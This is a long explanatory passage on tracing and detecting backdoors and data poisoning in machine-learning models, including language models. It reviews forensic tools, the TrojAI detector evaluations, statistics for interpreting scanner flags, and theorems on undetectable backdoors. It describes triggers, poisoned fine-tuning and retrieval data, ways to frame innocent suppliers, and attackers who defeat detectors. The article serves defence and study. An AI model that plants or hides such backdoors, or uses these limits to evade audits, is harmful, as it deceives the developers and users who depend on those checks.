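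Jia and colleagues also prove three theorems about the scores. Malicious clients, and honest clients with many examples of the target label, have an s at least as high as any other honest client's. A malicious client's gap s′ − s is no larger than any honest client's. The proofs assume that in every saved round, each malicious update favours the attacker's aim at least as much as every honest one does, and that honest clients with many examples of the target label favour that label at least as much as other honest clients do. They also assume that the loss is nearly linear, that every client takes part and that the second picture is real. The researchers acknowledge that some of these assumptions may not hold in practice. The theorems cover only the scores, so they don't limit how many honest clients the clustering step might flag as malicious.

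Weak attacks are harder to trace. When the malicious clients attacked only every tenth round, the trigger worked 11.6% of the time, and FLForensics flagged all 20 of them along with 10 honest clients. The method also needs a captured input that is part of the attack, not an ordinary error. An added check correctly identified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. The server also has to save the clients' updates during training. This took about 15 gigabytes for a small network, and the storage needed grows in proportion to the model's size.

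### Does tracing work for language models?

Many developers who publish a language model's weights keep its training data private, so an outside investigator often has nothing to search. A model can sometimes leak poisoned examples it memorised, but these show the poison's content and not its source. The developer has the data, but there may be far too much of it for tracing methods that repeatedly retrain the model. Most recent work therefore deals with fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller.

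Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Many methods compare gradients, much as FLForensics does. If a training example's gradient points in the same direction as the harmful output's gradient, training on that example made the output more likely. These methods can do badly on backdoors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a trigger. They then ranked the examples by estimated contribution to a triggered answer. With older methods, only 4% to 8% of the top 250 were poisoned, about what random selection would give.

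RepT uses activations instead of gradients for the weights. It describes each example by the activations at the end of the prompt and how those activations would have to change to make the first token of the answer more likely. It then ranks the training examples by how similar their descriptions are to that of the harmful output. More than 99% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned.

This may have been an easy test, because the poisoned prompts and the prompts that Li and colleagues traced all began with the same token, "TY". An investigator who knew the trigger could have found the poisoned examples with a text search. RepT would be more useful to an investigator who had the harmful exchange but couldn't tell which part of it was the trigger.

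*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for tracing poisoned data in models that complete computer code. The attacks made a model suggest insecure code, such as code that turns off a security check on internet connections. CodeTracer uses the prompt, the insecure completion and the fine-tuning files, and doesn't need the poisoned model itself. First, a language model describes what makes the completion unsafe and picks out the relevant code. A second program then finds the 500 fine-tuning files with the most similar code. Finally, a language model judges whether each of these files contains the same unsafe behaviour.

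Most of the tests had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code looks much like ordinary code, so it doesn't form a separate cluster. The small share of poisoned files may also have mattered, since the backdoor tests by Shan and colleagues typically used 10% poisoned data.

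CodeTracer wrongly flags a very small share of clean files, but these can make up most of the files it flags. In one test it flagged 40 clean files and nearly all 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. In the other tests with 20 poisoned files, it flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. Some of the flagged clean files may contain the same insecure code because a programmer made an honest mistake. CodeTracer can't distinguish these from poisoned files, because it looks for similar code and doesn't test which files the model learned from.

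The poison also doesn't have to resemble the behaviour it causes. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training text. They used optimisation to write the poisoned text, which made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. A search for the harmful output would find nothing in such a dataset, and CodeTracer would probably miss the poison too.

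Gradient methods could in principle find poison that looks unrelated to its effect, and they are becoming fast enough for large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and compressing the results. They tested the method on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for another.

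That is accurate enough to help a developer clean a dataset. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that best matched unsafe answers, which made the resulting models harder to attack and mostly preserved their abilities. But the matching is far too inaccurate to justify accusing the supplier of any one example, and the experiment didn't include deliberately poisoned data.

Many language models retrieve documents from a database before they answer, and an attacker can poison those documents without changing the model. For these systems, the investigator should check the documents before the training data. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a tool called RAGForensics classified poisoned texts with over 97.4% accuracy. Poisoned documents are also easier to confirm than poisoned training data, because the investigator can delete a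 suspicious document and ask the same question again.

### From a file to a person

All these methods identify examples or clients. To find out who was responsible, an investigator also needs reliable records of where each example came from and who handled it, often several collectors, labellers and brokers. Shan and colleagues note that a trace may lead to a dishonest supplier or to a server that somebody broke into, in which case the supplier is another victim. In federated learning, a malicious client may be a fake account or an honest participant's device under an attacker's control.

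A supplier may also deny having sent the poisoned examples. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) describes a system that trains on encrypted data from several participants and records a fingerprint, a hash and the source of each example. If an example later looks suspicious, the investigator can ask the participant who supplied it for the original and check it against the hash. A match proves that the model trained on that exact example, but not that the participant knew what was wrong with it. The investigator can't make this check if the participant has deleted the original.

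An attacker might also try to get someone else blamed. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an input whose trace leads to an innocent supplier, and recommend that a person review the result before anyone acts on it. Misleading CodeTracer is simpler, because it assumes that users report completions honestly. Someone could report an invented insecure completion that resembles a rival's code. The investigator can check the report by giving the model the same prompt. But a failure to reproduce the completion wouldn't prove that the user invented it, because some of the real backdoors in Gao and colleagues' tests worked on only 17% of prompts.

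Suppose all 300 mislabelled stop signs came from one account at a labelling company. The account's owner may have changed the labels deliberately, followed a badly written instruction, or had their password stolen. Login records and the instructions given to other labellers could help distinguish these explanations. If the pictures came from a public website, the investigator may have only a username or the name of whoever registered the web address, and either could be false.

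## How far can a verdict of clean or backdoored be trusted?

A test for backdoors can flag a clean model or pass a backdoored one. To judge how far to trust a verdict, an investigator needs to know how often each error happens, preferably on models the test's designers had never seen.

Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's summary, *TrojAI*, describes the aim as software that quickly and accurately detects backdoors in finished models before deployment.

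### How did TrojAI test its detectors?

IARPA paid some teams to build detectors and others, including NIST, to test them. In each round, the testers trained models for one kind of task, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models and identified which had backdoors, so that the other teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret.

Reese and colleagues describe how teams packaged their detectors as programs that could run unattended and sent them to NIST. NIST ran each detector on secret test models, on a machine cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so in principle they could have tuned a detector to the secret models by trial and error. To catch this, the testers kept a separate holdout set in most rounds and showed teams far less of their results on it. The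 research teams could not look at the secret models, because a person might have spotted a backdoor by trying out inputs. The scores therefore measure how well automatic tools perform, not what a patient investigator can do with a single model.

The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. The first round with large language models, in April 2024, had 12 published models, 12 test models and no holdout set. The reduction was partly deliberate, since a real investigator rarely has hundreds of labelled examples, but it makes the results for language models much less certain.

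The tests were easier than a real case in two ways. Half of the models had backdoors, which is surely far more than in ordinary use, and the testers generally left out models whose triggers didn't work reliably. The tests were harder in another way, because the testers trained models from scratch when they had the resources, so the detectors had no reference model to compare those models with.

### Which methods did best?

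The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, and later switched to AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. In August 2020, one trigger inversion entry had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by answering "50%" every time. A detector would score 6.19 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.2% on every model.

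The table compares the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in six rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
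| Language models, April 2024 | not reported | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis weakens on large, complex models and that trigger inversion did best overall. The results in the table are mostly consistent with this, although weight analysis was clearly better in September 2022. The two object detection rounds suggest that variety among the models matters as well as their size. The first round used one dataset and two network designs, which suits a classifier trained on labelled models, and the second used several datasets and designs.

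The report also makes trigger inversion look slightly better than it was, because it lists the method's results for 17 rounds and omits others where it may have done badly. Among the listed rounds, trigger inversion did worst on models that classify network traffic, where the best AUC was only 0.71. Results also varied between teams. In the February 2021 image classification round, one team's AUC was 0.61 and another's was 0.93.

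Even a detector with a high AUC can miss many backdoored models or flag many clean ones, depending on its threshold. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.93. If the investigator sets the threshold low enough to catch 88% of backdoored models, the detector will also flag 18% of clean ones. If the investigator raises the threshold until the detector flags only 1% of clean models, it will catch only 41% of backdoored ones.

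### Do detectors work on other models?

The testers took the detectors from three image classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each one on the models from the other two. This was a fairly mild test because the task was the same in all three rounds, but most detectors still did much worse outside their own round. One team's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the others. Another team's August detectors failed on the February models, but by February some of its detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

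They also looked for overfitting, where a detector learns quirks of the published models instead of the general marks of a backdoor. One team's second, third and fourth entries in February 2021 did very well on the published models and badly on the secret ones. Its fifth did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, and passed the programme's target. Scores were not much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams don't seem to have exploited their repeated submissions. An investigator should ignore any accuracy figure that comes from the models used to build the detector.

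Moving detectors to a different kind of model was harder still. The testers couldn't run an image detector on a text model, and adapting a method to each new field took the teams substantial work. A separate analysis found that many detectors worked well on new network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. An outside investigator may not know any of these for the suspect model. A sensible precaution is to train a few clean and backdoored models as similar to the suspect as possible and see whether the detector can tell them apart.

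Combining detectors helps somewhat. According to Reese and colleagues, combinations did better on the test models than single detectors, and combinations from several teams beat those from one team. The benefit was less consistent on the holdout models. The detectors' errors aren't independent, since many teams' detectors misjudged the same clean models, perhaps because of natural weaknesses. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of three detectors that are each right 80% of the time would be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. Because detectors share errors, flags from three of them are weaker evidence of a backdoor than three independent flags would be.

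### What about backdoors that seldom work?

An attacker doesn't always need a reliable trigger. If a sticker makes 5% of passing cars misread a sign, and 100 cars pass independently, the chance that at least one misreads it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%. Such a backdoor might leave fainter traces. The programme's ordinary rounds excluded models with backdoors like this, so they couldn't show whether detectors would miss them.

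The testers therefore went back to models they had rejected. The official round had required models that answer questions about a text to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The testers ran every detector submitted to the round on these models, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so weak backdoors were nearly as easy to detect as strong ones.

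The result for large language models was less reassuring. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors ranked the official test models perfectly. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. With so few models, it isn't clear how much of the variation was luck, but a perfect score on strong backdoors evidently doesn't guarantee good results on weak ones.

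Detection also depended on how the testers had planted the backdoor, which an investigator wouldn't know in the case of a real attacker. The testers fitted linear probes to the activations of models from this round to tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.998 when the training examples had put the payload immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when they had put it at a random later position.

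### Is detection hopeless for language models?

Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis. They argue that the traditional methods are obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search and because triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in their own April 2024 round.

This is probably because the round was fairly easy. The models were versions of one public model with 7 billion weights, and both the triggers and the payloads were fixed text. BAIT, the scanner that won the round, searches for fixed payloads. On a larger collection of 125 language models, including three of OpenAI's closed models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

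Later results also suggest that the bleak view is too general. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Khilar recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. Detection now seems quite feasible for fixed-phrase triggers in models of moderate size.

None of these results covers the largest current models, and they provide little evidence about triggers that depend on meaning. They also mostly assume an attacker who isn't trying to defeat the particular detector. When Khilar tested the method against two kinds of attacker who knew how it worked, it failed to return a trigger token for any of the attackers' 24 models. Khilar also cites an attempt to train a model to read other models' weights, which recovered none of 100 triggers.

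### What does a flag mean?

The results for Microsoft's scanner can be used to work out how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this doesn't mean that its false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no alarms on 13 clean models is (1 − p)¹³. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

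p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have a 1 in 20 chance of making no errors on this test.

Now suppose that a company scans 10,000 models and that one in 100 has a backdoor. The scanner detects 36/41, or about 88%, of the backdoored models. At the 21% limit, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
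| Clean | 2,079 | 7,821 | 9,900 |

Only 88 of the 2,167 flagged models have a backdoor, so a flagged model has a 4% chance of being backdoored. This is the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance would be 47%, and with 0.1% it would be 90%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would have to test 2,995.

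The share of models that have backdoors matters just as much. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models are backdoored, a flag from the same scanner would mean at least an 81% chance of a backdoor. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that chance could be as low as 0.4%.

A model that has just failed in a suspicious way is more likely to have a backdoor than one picked at random. The calculation is easier with odds:

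odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false-alarm rate

With the figures above, a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.88/0.21 ≈ 4.2. If the investigator put the chance of a backdoor at 20% before the scan (odds of 1 to 4), a flag raises it to about 51%. That justifies examining the model further, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone. A flag from a second test can raise the odds further, though by less than the same formula suggests if both tests tend to make the same mistakes.

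If the scanner doesn't flag the model, the odds that it is backdoored are multiplied by 0.12/0.79 ≈ 0.15, and the chance falls from 20% to about 4%. However, the 88% detection rate comes from 41 models with the same trigger and payload, and even for that backdoor the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 95%. The scanner may flag models with some other kinds of backdoor no more often than clean models, in which case passing the scan would leave the odds unchanged. A report should therefore name the kinds of backdoor the investigator tested for, and not simply call the model clean.

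### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

Better detectors might reduce these errors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient examiner can detect. An examiner is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Methods whose computing time grows faster than that quickly become impractical as the problem grows.

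"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but this won't reveal the backdoor.

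Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from the dishonest firm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

| Pr[T(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[T(h) = "backdoored"] |

is negligible. In other words, every efficient test flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often. In the odds formula, the detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, so neither a flag nor its absence tells the investigator anything.

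Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier, but gives no guarantee against an examiner who can read the weights. An examiner who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, even with the original to compare. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. Without the key, an investigator who had recordings of several attacks still couldn't make a new input that sets off the backdoor.

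The second result holds even when the examiner has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple kinds of network, which compute many random features from the input and learn how to combine them. One uses random Fourier features (waves with random frequencies), and the other has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The proof for the first assumes that nobody can efficiently solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof for the second assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard.

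Neither of these networks resembles the deep network in a car, but later work has extended the result. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues showed that backdoors in pretrained image networks, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, can also be computationally undetectable from the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for a class of deep feedforward networks, the weights of clean and backdoored models are statistically almost the same, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart. Khilar points out that these limits also apply to recovering triggers, because anyone who could recover a working trigger could use it to detect the backdoor.

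These theorems also matter for adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, but that has an adversarial example for every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying that a finished classifier is robust.

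A company could try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways, each with a weakness:

- The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, with properly random numbers. This adds a lot of computation, and doesn't help if the company also relies on the trainer to design the program.
- The company could train the model further. The backdoors from the first result can survive this.
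- The company could add random noise to every input. This works only if the company knows how large the attacker's changes are.

In TrojAI's tests of methods for removing backdoors, teams reduced the effect of the triggers but couldn't guarantee that a model was clean afterwards.

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist if the assumptions hold and the attacker controls the finished model or the randomness in its training. This doesn't show that backdoors in real models are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that those planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

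### What favours the defender?

Other theorems connect defence with learning. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a program can find a nearly correct function in a reasonable time from a manageable number of labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a game studied by Christiano and colleagues (2025), in which an attacker picks a backdoored function from a class and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists if the class is efficiently learnable, but that none exists for the class of all circuits of moderate (polynomial) size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible.

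Khilar cites a formula for the best confidence a defender can achieve in this kind of setting:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F) measures how flexible the class of functions F is, ε is how often the backdoored function differs from the original on ordinary inputs, and Θ hides a constant factor. If VC(F) is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, the product of VC(F) and ε is 0.001 and the defender can be almost certain. If they differ on one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the formula may guarantee nothing better than a coin toss. For networks with billions of weights, VC(F) is so large that the formula provides little practical assurance.

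Kaneko's own theorem concerns backdoors planted through poisoned data. It treats the trigger as a rule V, which says for each input whether it should set off the backdoor. The theorem assumes that information about V enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and that these examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later be used. The argument is short:

1. The attacker labels a set of examples according to V and runs a training program on them.
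2. If the attack succeeds, the resulting model misbehaves on new inputs that satisfy V and behaves normally on the others. The program has therefore learned V from the examples.
3. A defender who has equally many labelled examples can run the same program and learn V just as well.

The reconstructed rule makes the same kinds of error as the backdoor. Suppose half of the inputs are triggered, and the backdoor fails on 5% of those and activates on 1% of the others. The reconstruction is then wrong on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3% of all inputs. So an attacker can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Keeping part of the rule secret doesn't help, because the training program has to learn that part from the same examples.

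Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the program multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. For example, with three numbers instead of 16 and secret weights of 5, 700 and 33, the input (10, 3, 100) gives 5,450 and a remainder of 330, so it isn't a trigger. Changing the last number to 106 gives a remainder of 528, so the new input is a trigger.

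With 10,000 triggered examples, the models applied the easy rule correctly to 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's reconstructions were right on 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing. The poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the hard rule to new ones. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words, and the attacker's and defender's accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

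The theorem assumes a defender who already has the weights and many examples correctly labelled as triggered or not, so it doesn't show that an investigator can find out whether a model has a backdoor. After a single crash, the investigator may have only one example. Kaneko tried to generate labelled examples by using PICCOLO, an existing trigger inversion method, to propose likely triggers, then labelling them by how the backdoored model responded. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when ten strings had to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

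The theorem is more useful to a developer who has found the poisoned training data. The model learned its rule from those examples, so the developer could use them to reconstruct the rule and check whether the sticker from the junction satisfies it. Kaneko didn't test this on images.

The attacker's access determines which of these theorems applies. If the carmaker trained the network itself and an outsider could only add labelled pictures, Kaneko's result rules out a trigger rule that is impossible to reconstruct in principle. The result gives no such assurance when an outside firm trained the network and delivered only the finished file, because the firm could have planted a backdoor another way, and no set of passed tests can rule out every backdoor. The carmaker's records of who ran the training can therefore matter as much to a verdict of "clean" as the scan.
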